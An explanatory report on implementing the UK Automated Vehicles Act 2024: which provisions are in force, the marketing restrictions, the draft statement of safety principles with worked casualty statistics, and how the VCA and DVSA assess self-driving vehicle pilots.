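# Implementing the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024: secondary legislation and timetable

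## The Act, its timetable and what is in force

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the UK statute on self-driving vehicles in England, Wales and Scotland. It sets up a procedure for approving them, establishes who is legally responsible for how they drive, and gives the government powers over the companies behind them. The Act became law when it received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but most of it is not yet in force. Much of it consists of powers under which ministers must write detailed rules, known as secondary legislation. Ministers must also set the date each section takes effect. The government aims to complete this work in the second half of 2027. Ahead of the rest of the system, companies have been able to apply since May 2026 for permits to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles or vehicles on trial.

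### What the Act provides

The central decision in the scheme is authorisation, the Transport Secretary's decision that a vehicle may drive itself on the road. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test in section 1. The test requires that the vehicle has been designed or adapted so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and that it can do so safely and legally.

The Act defines each of those words. A vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Driver assistance systems in ordinary cars do not qualify, because the driver has to keep watching the road. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. When assessing safety, the Transport Secretary must have particular regard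 to a statement of safety principles, which so far exists only in draft. The result also depends on place and conditions, so a vehicle might pass for motorways but fail for city streets. Its authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances it may drive itself.

Responsibility then falls on up to three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company, usually the developer or manufacturer, that answers for how the vehicle drives itself. Every authorised vehicle must have one at all times. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test.
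- The user-in-charge is a person in a position to take control, in practice someone in the driving seat, who is not driving because the self-driving feature is engaged.
- The no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed company that oversees journeys with no such person on board. Its job is to detect problems during the journey and respond to them.

A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. This immunity ends if the vehicle demands that the person take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the person has chosen to leave. It also does not protect someone who tampers with the equipment to make the feature work outside its authorised conditions.

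If an authorised car runs a red light, the person in the driving seat commits no offence, but the Transport Secretary can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, compensate other road users or pay a financial penalty. A single infraction is also sufficient grounds for varying, suspending or withdrawing the authorisation without the company's agreement. This supervision of vehicles already on the road is called in-use regulation, and it also requires the Transport Secretary to publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles perform. Separately, the Act provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. In *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Simon Lightwood (2025) compared this function to the existing investigation branches for aviation and rail.

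Parts 4 and 5 of the Act are partly separate from this scheme. Part 4 restricts how businesses may advertise vehicles that are not authorised. Part 5 creates the passenger service permit, which exempts a service from the laws on taxis, private hire vehicles and buses. Those laws were written for vehicles with drivers. A permit can cover trials to develop self-driving vehicles as well as finished vehicles, so ministers could bring Part 5 into force before the authorisation scheme existed.

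### How sections come into force

Only Part 7 took effect on the day of Royal Assent, according to the Act's official explanatory notes. It contains definitions, rules on disclosing information and the procedure for making regulations, so nothing changed for anyone building or using a vehicle. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) found that every other part was still awaiting a start date in August 2025.

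Ministers need two kinds of regulations to change that. Commencement regulations bring named sections into force on a given date. Section 99 lets the Transport Secretary set different dates for different purposes, and the Act doesn't require consultation or a vote in Parliament for these regulations. The regulations that contain the rules themselves take longer. Ministers must first consult representative organisations. Most of these regulations then follow the negative procedure, in which a minister signs them and they stand unless either House votes to annul them. A few, including those that will cap financial penalties on self-driving companies, need approval from both Houses in advance.

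Some powers in the Act cannot be used until a further condition is met, even if their sections are in force. Police and vehicle examiners, for example, cannot seize a vehicle under the Act until regulations settle what happens to it afterwards. The most important condition, in section 2(10), is that Parliament must approve the statement of safety principles before the Transport Secretary may authorise any vehicle.

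The first commencement regulations (SI 2025/1339) took effect on 1 January 2026. They brought only two sections fully into force, both of which amend older offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988. Section 55 extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to equipment that controls its motion without a person inside, and to the software in that equipment. Section 56 extends the rules on defective or unsuitable parts to software. The regulations also commenced sections 78, 88 and 89, but only for the purpose of making regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. This let ministers make rules on marketing and permits, but the criminal offences in sections 78 and 88 were not yet in force.

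The second set of commencement regulations (SI 2026/437) dates from 20 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations*. On 15 May it brought into force nearly all of Part 5 and section 93, which lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information on speed limits, road closures and similar measures in a form that vehicles can use. Three days after the second set was signed, the government laid the regulations that set out how permits work, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*.

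The second instrument left out some provisions of Part 5, including section 84, which provides for compliance notices and fines against permit holders who breach their permit conditions. Until section 84 is in force, the main sanction available under Part 5 is to vary, suspend or withdraw the permit, which is poorly suited to a minor breach.

The order of the remaining steps will also matter, because commencing section 53 before authorisations and licences were available would make driverless pilots unlawful unless transitional rules protected them. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless the vehicle has an authorised feature for such journeys and a licensed operator oversees them. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment where someone dies.

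### The target date

The Conservative government that took the Act through Parliament said self-driving vehicles could be on British roads as soon as 2026. It lost office in July 2024. By February 2025 the new government's guidance page, *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, gave 2027 as the year for implementing the Act, and by June 2025 the government was aiming for the second half of 2027. The 2026 and 2027 dates are not quite comparable, because the first was for vehicles on the road and the second is for a complete legal framework.

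On 10 June 2025 Lilian Greenwood (2025), then a junior transport minister, announced that the government would bring the permit regulations forward, subject to consultation, so that companies could run pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver from spring 2026. She said this would give businesses the confidence to invest. It offered developers a route to market more than a year ahead of the full system.

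Much of the remaining wait results from the Act itself and the order in which ministers have done the work. The consultation on the draft safety principles opened on 17 June 2026 and ran until September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood said that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027. No vehicle can be authorised before Parliament votes on the statement, so none can be authorised in 2026. The government did not ask for evidence on most of the other rules, including authorisation, operator licensing and sanctions, until December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* gives 5 March 2026 as the closing date. Work on technical approval of vehicles also depends on international regulations under negotiation at the United Nations Economic Commission for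 Europe, which Britain does not control.

The government has met some interim deadlines and missed others. The permits arrived in spring 2026, as Greenwood had promised. The marketing rules, which Greenwood hoped to have in effect in early 2026, will start about a year late, although they are short and had broad support. In June 2025 the consultation on the safety principles was due "in the coming months", but it took a year to appear. Lightwood nevertheless kept the framework's target of the second half of 2027 in a letter to the House of Commons Transport Committee on 17 June 2026, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) summarises. Parliament has yet to pass the safety principles, and the main regulations are still to come. Another delay of about a year would push the framework into 2028.

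Ministers justify the effort largely by economic growth. Lightwood's April 2026 statement on permits cited private investment and high-skilled jobs but gave no figure for either. Heidi Alexander, the Transport Secretary, gave a figure of 38,000 jobs by the middle of the next decade. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, attributes this figure to a consultancy report and objects that Alexander never explained how the jobs would come about, while thousands of drivers would surely lose theirs. Wolmar is a declared sceptic of the technology, but the objection is fair, because the net effect on employment depends on jobs lost as well as jobs created.

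There is also a complaint that central government, not Transport for London, is dictating when driverless services reach the capital. Wolmar drew this point from the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), which he welcomed.

### Who is doing the work

The government launched the Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme in 2024 to carry out the policy, legislative and operational work together. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), the government unit that leads on policy, delivers it jointly with the Department for Transport, the Department for Business and Trade and four operational bodies:

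- the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves vehicle types and assesses self-driving capability;
- the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which enforces vehicle standards and handles passenger service permits;
- the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, which keeps the records of drivers and vehicles;
- National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads.

An expert advisory panel gives the programme independent advice, and the team also consults academics and companies.

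The programme's published objectives go beyond drafting regulations. They include building a body that can investigate incidents, checking that vehicles can withstand cyber-attacks, adapting the Highway Code and insurance rules, and making sure that government has the skills and equipment to supervise the vehicles. The agency that has to apply a section of the Act needs staff and test methods by the date a minister brings that section into force.

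### The marketing restrictions

The next fixed date is 7 January 2027, when the Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 take effect. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that ministers signed them on 1 July 2026 and laid them before Parliament on 7 July under the negative procedure. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, the regulations are meant to distinguish clearly between vehicles that drive themselves and systems that only assist a driver.

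The regulations reserve eight terms, with their grammatical variations: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the single words "automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe what the vehicle as a whole can do. A manufacturer can therefore still advertise a car with "autonomous emergency braking", provided the advertisement does not suggest that the car drives itself.

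Section 81(5) allows the protected terms to be used for vehicles listed under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the earlier procedure for recognising that a vehicle can drive itself. Without this provision, nobody would be entitled to use the terms, because no vehicle can yet be authorised. The Department for Transport's consultation page on the terms, *Automated vehicles* (2025), accordingly describes them as reserved for vehicles that are "authorised or listed".

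Section 79 adds a broader offence for communications likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whatever words they use. Lightwood told the Transport Committee that the government would rely on this offence to deal with terms such as "robotaxi" and "AI driver", according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). A company cannot defend itself by proving that its unauthorised car does drive itself, because the section requires the court to assume that it does not.

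Both offences carry up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, and they can apply to conduct anywhere in the world if the message is likely to come to the attention of people who use vehicles in Great Britain. Company directors can be personally liable. The same advertisement may also breach general consumer law. Morgan Lewis notes that the Competition and Markets Authority can enforce that law without going to court first and impose a penalty of up to 10% of global turnover.

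The marketing regulations list eight protected terms, but the related offences need separate commencement regulations to take effect. The official text of the Act, with annotations up to 12 June 2026, shows section 78 in force only for making regulations and sections 79 to 81 not in force. Morgan Lewis reported in July that commencement regulations would bring all of Part 4 into force on 7 January 2027.

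### Status in December 2026

The table groups the Act's provisions by the stage they have reached. "Consulted on" includes the 2025–26 call for evidence, an early step that gathered material for later regulations. Most provisions in the last group need only a start date.

| Stage | Provisions | Date and step |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Part 7: general provisions | 20 May 2024, Royal Assent |
| In force | Part 2, sections 55–56: tampering and unsuitable parts | 1 January 2026, SI 2025/1339 |
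| In force | Part 5: passenger service permits, except section 84 (civil sanctions) and section 89(8)(b) and (10) | 15 May 2026, SI 2026/437 |
| In force | Part 6, section 93: information from traffic authorities | 15 May 2026, SI 2026/437 |
| Made, not yet in force | Part 4: marketing restrictions | Regulations made 1 July 2026, effective 7 January 2027; Morgan Lewis expects the offences to start the same day |
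| Consulted on | Part 1, section 2: statement of safety principles | Consultation on draft, June to September 2026 |
| Consulted on | Rest of Part 1: authorisation, operator licensing, in-use regulation, sanctions | Call for evidence, 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 |
| Consulted on | Part 2, sections 46–52: user-in-charge | Same call for evidence |
| Consulted on | Part 3, sections 60–77: incident investigation | Same call for evidence |
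| Consulted on | Part 6, section 91: vehicle type approval | Same call for evidence |
| Not yet consulted on | Part 2, sections 53–54: new driving offences; Part 3, sections 57–59: stopping and seizure; Part 6, section 92: roadside testing | Absent from the topics Lightwood listed on 4 December 2025 |

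## The statement of safety principles

The statement of safety principles will determine how safe a vehicle must be before it may drive itself on British roads. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September. The draft contains ten principles and an overall standard that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Most of the disagreement is about that standard, because the Act also allows ministers to set a higher one.

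### What the Act requires

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the statement two uses. The first is at authorisation, where section 1 requires the Transport Secretary to have "particular regard" to it. This gives the principles considerable weight, but a weakness on one of them would not automatically rule a vehicle out.

The statement's second use comes once vehicles are on the road, when the Transport Secretary's yearly report under section 38 must cover how far the performance of authorised vehicles is consistent with it. The first reporting year starts in the month of the first authorisation. If that authorisation comes in the second half of 2027, the first report cannot appear before the second half of 2028.

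Lightwood told Parliament that ministers may also consider the statement when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. The draft does not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a user-in-charge, which the government plans to address in other rules.

Section 2 sets two aims for the principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

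Before the statement goes to Parliament, the Transport Secretary must consult organisations representing the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. Both Houses must approve the first version, but a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The two aims also apply to revisions, so a future minister could raise the standard without a vote but could not lower it below that of careful and competent drivers. Section 2 still needs a start date. It was not in force in August 2026, according to the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

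### How ministers arrived at the standard

The phrase comes from road traffic law, which expects human drivers to be competent and careful. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, considered it as one of three possible standards in the review that led to the Act:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
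- safer overall than the average human driver.

Only the third option refers to an average, and it could allow a vehicle that is only slightly safer than a population that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. According to the Department for Transport, everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions decided that the acceptable level of risk was a political question and recommended in January 2022 that ministers publish a standard.

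The Conservative government proposed the first option in August 2022. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% of the 66 relevant responses supported it, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. None of the opponents thought the standard was too strict. Respondents on both sides asked what it would mean in practice, and a UK Parliament committee called the proposal "too weak and too vague". Ministers kept the standard and promised that the statement of safety principles would explain it.

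The present government returned to the question with a call for evidence from 10 June to 1 September 2025. The Department for Transport received 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations. Among the organisations, safety and road user groups sent the most responses, 11, followed by research, consultancy and professional bodies with ten and insurers with nine. Vehicle developers and manufacturers sent seven, as did trade bodies. The department recorded none from disability groups or academic institutions. The absence of disability groups matters because many respondents worried that vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs or people who move in unusual ways.

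Respondents did not agree on a definition of careful and competent driving. They described it through examples, such as anticipating hazards, braking smoothly and obeying the Highway Code. A few doubted that anyone could define it, since the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless driving.

### What the public workshops found

The government also commissioned research with members of the public. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility, with the research company DJS Research, held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in rural Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers, and 84 people took part. Participants discussed casualty figures, questioned an expert and judged how a careful and competent driver would have acted in various situations. They completed surveys before and after their workshop.

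The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) shows that the share of participants who considered the "careful and competent" standard a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% beforehand to 72.6% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The sample was too small and selective to represent the country, and the increase partly reflects what the organisers told participants. Many first took "careful and competent" to mean average, and accepted the standard once the organisers explained, with a graph, that it meant much better than average. The researchers acknowledged that this explanation may have produced more support than the phrase alone would have.

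Participants also did not want companies to assess themselves. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 chose independent certification or audit, while 16 chose collision and injury data from vehicles in service. One driving instructor suggested the standard of an experienced instructor, and another participant proposed the advanced driving test, an idea that others liked.

### The ten draft principles

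The principles cover how a vehicle drives, how it treats other people, how it affects overall road safety, and where it may operate. The table groups them by subject and keeps the draft's numbering.

| Subject | Principle | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions |
| Driving | 2. Maintain control at all times | Smooth and stable driving, even when something unexpected happens |
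| Driving | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Timely action to avoid or reduce harm |
| Driving | 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Adjusting the driving to keep safe margins |
| Other people | 5. Behave predictably | Driving in a way others understand, with clear signals |
| Other people | 7. Interact safely with all road users | Consideration for those most at risk, including cyclists, children and disabled people |
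| Other people | 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Responding to instructions from them and other authorised officials |
| Overall safety | 6. Improve road safety for everyone | Minimising risk, with no disproportionate increase for any group |
| Limits and location | 9. Operate only within design limits | Recognising those limits and having a plan if the vehicle may exceed them |
| Limits and location | 10. Suit the territory | Using human driving data that reflect local conditions and law-abiding, unimpaired British drivers |

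Nearly all the principles describe behaviour, and the Department for Transport gives two main reasons. Respondents and workshop participants naturally described good driving in terms of what a driver does, and examiners can test behaviour before a vehicle goes into service. The DVSA and VCA have already adapted the framework used by driving examiners for this purpose. The Dutch vehicle authority is developing a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which compares the system with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

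The approach depends on the Department for Transport's stated assumption that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and that road safety will improve. That is plausible, but a test drive contains few of the rare situations that lead to serious crashes. Some respondents also pointed out to the department that automated vehicles vary less than people, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake whenever a particular situation arose. That would endanger far more people than one human driver who passed a test with a single weakness.

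Unlike the other principles, Principle 6 describes a result. No one can show before authorisation that a single vehicle will improve road safety across Great Britain, so this principle will be easier to apply in the yearly assessment. It developed from a proposed principle on equality and fairness, which 85% of respondents to that question supported. The aim is to prevent any one group, such as motorcyclists, from becoming less safe while average safety improves.

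The draft does not rank the principles. If a vehicle has to cross a road marking to let an ambulance through, principles 1 and 8 could conflict, and the Transport Secretary would have to decide how much weight to give each.

### Why the draft has no numerical target

Some respondents and workshop participants suggested a measurable target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this for now. It argued that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that collision risk varies between types of road, and that problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. Casualty figures also arrive too late to inform a decision about a vehicle that has not yet entered service.

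A worked example shows how serious the first problem is. The Department for Transport reported that 1,711 people were killed on British roads in 2022 and that about 28,000 are seriously injured each year. Traffic came to roughly 325 billion vehicle miles, so about 90 people were killed or seriously injured per billion miles.

Suppose a pilot has 100 cars and each drives 50,000 miles a year. Together they cover 5 million miles. At the average human rate, the expected number of people killed or seriously injured is:

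90 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 5,000,000 = 0.45 a year

A fleet as dangerous as average human drivers would therefore have about a 64% chance of completing its first year without killing or seriously injuring anyone, so such a year would be only weak evidence of safety.

The rule of three gives the distance needed for stronger evidence. If casualties occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none falls to about 5% once the expected number reaches three. Dividing three by the human rate gives the number of casualty-free miles that would show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is below the human average:

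3 ÷ (90 ÷ 1,000,000,000) ≈ 33 million miles

The pilot would need almost seven years to drive that far. A single casualty during that time would raise the requirement to about 53 million miles, which would take more than ten years. For deaths alone, the distance is about 570 million miles, which would take over a century.

These figures are only for showing that the fleet is safer than average, and the proposed standard is higher. If careful and competent drivers caused half as many casualties per mile as the average driver, the pilot would need 67 million casualty-free miles to show that it was safer than they are. The national rate is only a rough guide to any particular city, but even if the rate on the pilot's roads were twice as high, the pilot would need more than three years without a casualty to show that it was safer than average.

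The department is therefore right that the first authorisations cannot be based on a casualty target. The argument is weaker for later monitoring. A fleet of 10,000 cars with the same mileage per car would cover 33 million miles in less than a month. Minor collisions and traffic infractions are also more common than serious injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. The workshop researchers recommended that the government define outcome measures as well as behaviours. The draft adopts the behaviours but contains no outcome measures, although it commits ministers to assessing every year whether the Act's two aims are being met.

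Industry bodies disagree about how to measure safety. In its response to the call for evidence, ITS UK (2025), which represents transport technology companies, asked for a numerical risk profile that compares each vehicle with human drivers. The technology trade body techUK argued that no single measure would suit all vehicles and conditions, and that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics would be largely ineffective until self-driving vehicles were as widespread as conventional ones. It preferred to rely on the evidence that manufacturers will produce under the UN regulation on automated driving systems.

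### What the draft leaves out

The government left several subjects out of the statement because it considers other parts of the system better suited to them:

- **Cyber security and explainability:** Cyber security would come under technical approval and the wider regulatory framework. The government also wants to deal elsewhere with explainability, meaning the ability to establish why a vehicle acted as it did.
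- **Software updates and learning from incidents:** Conditions attached to an authorisation could require the self-driving entity to keep vehicles up to date and share what it learns.
- **Passenger safety and wellbeing:** Where nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, the licensed operator would deal with problems during the journey.
- **Cooperation with investigations:** The Act already contains separate powers to obtain information and investigate incidents.

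In the call for evidence, 61% of those who answered agreed with the proposed exclusions and 26% disagreed. Most opponents wanted a principle on cyber security, explainability or both. Some told the Department for Transport that technical approval happens at a fixed point, while security threats keep changing. Others thought people would not trust a vehicle whose decisions nobody could explain.

The choice of document matters because section 38 requires the yearly assessment to cover consistency with the statement. Ministers may include cyber security or passenger wellbeing in that assessment, but the section does not oblige them to if the statement omits those topics.

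### The dispute over a higher standard

The Act permits a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the government chose "equivalent". The draft describes this as a minimum.

Supporters of a higher standard think matching a good human driver is too modest a goal for a self-driving vehicle, which can watch in every direction at once and does not get tired, drunk or distracted. Some respondents thought the lower standard implied accepting the current number of deaths. Others expected the public to be less forgiving of machines than of people. DWF's *Is public confidence slowing the development of self driving cars* (2025) also recommended a standard above careful and competent.

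The professional body for transport and highways, CIHT (2026), took the same position in its response to the draft. It wants self-driving vehicles to bring a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries. CIHT also argues that the wording of principle 7 is too weak and that vehicles should give priority to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It asks for principles on cyber security and on passengers' personal safety, because people travelling alone may feel vulnerable if they cannot change the route or get out quickly.

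CIHT also objects that safer vehicles could still make the roads more dangerous if they created enough extra traffic, a problem that a higher standard for each vehicle would not resolve. If self-driving cars replaced ordinary cars and caused 20% fewer casualties per mile, but people travelled 30% more miles by car, total casualties would rise by 4%. The vehicles could therefore meet the Act's first aim but not its second, so CIHT proposes a further principle on managing additional traffic.

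The Department for Transport makes three main points in reply. Careful and competent drivers are already safer than average drivers, so matching them should reduce casualties. Nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent, and many of the behaviours suggested for a higher standard were also suggested for the lower one. A stricter British rule could also go beyond the draft UN regulation, which uses the careful and competent standard, and so delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

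The second point is the least convincing, because the department also concedes that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the call for evidence. The argument about delay is stronger, but it depends on how difficult developers would find a higher standard to meet. The department's own evidence suggests that at least one developer is already well ahead of average drivers.

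That evidence comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States. Its peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The department cites reductions of 85% in crashes causing serious injury, 92% in crashes injuring pedestrians, and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among the general driving population.

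The results are impressive, and the insurance study supports the crash research with a different kind of record, although Waymo supplied the data. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because such crashes are rare enough that a few more could change the percentage considerably. At the British rate, average drivers would kill or seriously injure only about five people over 56.7 million miles, though the rate in American cities will differ.

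Both comparisons also use ordinary drivers, so neither directly shows whether Waymo matches careful and competent ones. Under principle 10, any comparison offered as evidence for authorisation should reflect similar locations and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The American results would not meet that condition on their own. The department warns that they come from one company and may not apply to others or to future services in Britain.

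The choice between "equivalent" and "higher" may matter less than how strictly officials apply the behavioural tests, since the draft attaches no number to either. This is also the main concern of some supporters of the draft. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) welcomes it as a sound basis for regulation but asks for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. Insurers have a similar interest because they need to know how much risk they are covering. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) told its members in June that it would respond to the consultation but did not state a position.

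The government has promised to publish a summary of the responses with its reply. Ministers can still change the standard or the principles until they lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

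## How the VCA and DVSA assess and monitor vehicles

Until authorisation becomes available, companies can apply to run vehicles without a safety driver under a pilot scheme, which opened to applications in May 2026. The scheme relies on older laws, and the VCA and the DVSA do much of the assessment. Both agencies are due to have permanent roles once the Act applies in full.

### From first talks to the road

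A pilot has no safety driver, and a vehicle that still needs one does not qualify. In a trial, a safety driver must always be ready to take control. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), written on behalf of CCAV, sets out the rules for trials. A company needs no special permission for a trial without passengers if it obeys ordinary traffic law. It should also follow a code of practice, which is not legally binding but which a court may take into account after an incident.

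A developer might want to use an ordinary car, fitted with sensors and computers, as a driverless taxi in part of a city. The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), advises the developer to talk to the VCA, the DVSA and CCAV well before it applies. These bodies will want to know about the vehicle, the driving system, the supporting organisations and the commercial plans. The formal application then describes where and when the service will run, how staff will maintain the cars and which legal exemptions the developer needs. Officials check that the application is complete, and may ask to see the car drive, before they agree to a full assessment.

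The car also needs registration and vehicle approval, which certifies that it meets technical requirements. There are several routes to approval, including multi-stage approval, which may suit a developer that modifies another company's car, and individual vehicle approval, which is for vehicles built as one-offs or in very small numbers.

A car without a driver's seat or manual controls would probably fail approval, because Britain has not yet adapted its approval rules to such designs. A special order would not solve this, since approval is a separate requirement. In June 2026 a United Nations forum amended about 90 vehicle regulations to cover vehicles without driver controls too, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That should help, because most British technical requirements for cars come from UN regulations. Others come from inherited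 EU law, which ministers may have to amend themselves.

The developer next needs a vehicle special order, which the VCA issues on the Transport Secretary's behalf. The taxi needs one because regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 forbids leaving a vehicle on the road with its engine running and no licensed driver attending it. The rule is minor, but most of the safety assessment happens in deciding whether to grant the exemption from it. To obtain the exemption, the developer must satisfy all the scheme's requirements for the vehicle, the safety evidence and the operator. The order identifies the individual cars it covers and sets conditions for that pilot.

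If the application succeeds, officials recommend the car for listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Transport Secretary can list a vehicle that can drive itself safely, and can lawfully be used that way, in at least some circumstances. Once the car is listed, the official registration record can show that it is self-driving, and the 2018 Act's insurance rules apply to it. If the car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The taxi service would also need a passenger service permit, but a company that only delivered goods would not.

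### What officials examine

The central document is the safety case, in which the company argues, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users. The company must also have internal processes, called a safety management system, for finding and controlling risks during development and on the road.

Officials audit those processes, including whether the company's simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence. They review the safety case and then carry out spot checks in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Some reliance on the company is unavoidable, because no agency could drive the tens of millions of miles needed for statistical proof. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the company and officials check whether it is reliable, so the quality of the assessment depends on how well the auditors understand the company's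 methods.

Evidence from other countries will be especially difficult to judge. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless services arrived there, and who questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee was not convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex road network. Officials can investigate this through the pilot scheme, because each application must define where the vehicle will operate and they can test the vehicle on real roads.

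The DVSA and VCA have adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners into behavioural competencies for assessing how an automated vehicle drives. The Department for Transport intends the agencies to use these first for special orders and expects the competencies to support authorisation later. Pilots will let the agencies try the method before they make decisions that transfer legal responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. The competencies support the rest of the assessment but cannot replace it, because a person who handles one junction well will usually cope with a similar one, while software may fail over a difference that a human examiner would barely notice.

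Cyber security and software updates are assessed in parallel, based on UN Regulations 155 and 156. These regulations apply to manufacturers and do not cover the control centre from which staff support the vehicles. An attacker who got into that centre could interfere with a whole fleet, so operators must also assess themselves against a National Cyber Security Centre framework and supply evidence. The company must tell the VCA about certain hardware and software changes before making them, and officials decide for each pilot which changes it must report.

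### The people behind the vehicle

Staff in a control centre may only advise the driving system, for example by identifying an object in the road or suggesting a way around it. The system remains responsible for the driving. The operator has to show that delays and gaps in the communications link will not make this remote advice unsafe, and that the vehicle has a fallback if the link fails.

Operators must also be able to detect problems with vehicles, passengers and loads during a journey. They need procedures for maintenance, incidents and checks before each deployment, and insurance for the vehicles and the wider operation. Officials read the documents, then visit the site before the pilot starts to see whether staff follow them. The DVSA separately considers background checks, working hours and access to control centres. It expects more detail from operators that run many vehicles or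 have more control over them.

The incident plan must explain how emergency services can get into a vehicle, stop it from moving and free trapped passengers. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of poor coordination between driverless vehicles and emergency services.

Once a pilot is running, the Department for Transport requires the company to report regularly and within set deadlines, which run from the time it learns of an event:

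| Type of event | Initial notification | Short-term report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety occurrences, such as collisions and traffic infractions | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Cyber incidents affecting a vehicle | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Cyber incidents affecting the operator | 72 hours | 30 days |

The special order specifies which safety occurrences the company must report. Officials can revoke the order if the company breaks its conditions, including the reporting rules. It is too early to judge how well this works for passenger services, because the driverless permit route was still unused in early September 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

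### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Much of the pilot assessment follows the UN regulation on automated driving systems, which is not yet in force. The regulation requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, credible test methods and a safety case. Vehicles must record safety data, and manufacturers must keep reporting on how the vehicles perform. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs.

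The pilot guidance published on 31 March 2026 refers to the draft regulation presented one session before the UN forum's final vote. Negotiators later changed the requirements on data recording and on fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue driving normally. Companies that worked from the earlier draft may therefore need to revise their evidence. The Department for Transport warned applicants that both the guidance and its position on the regulation could change.

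The forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will become UN Regulation No. 185 and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after adoption, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

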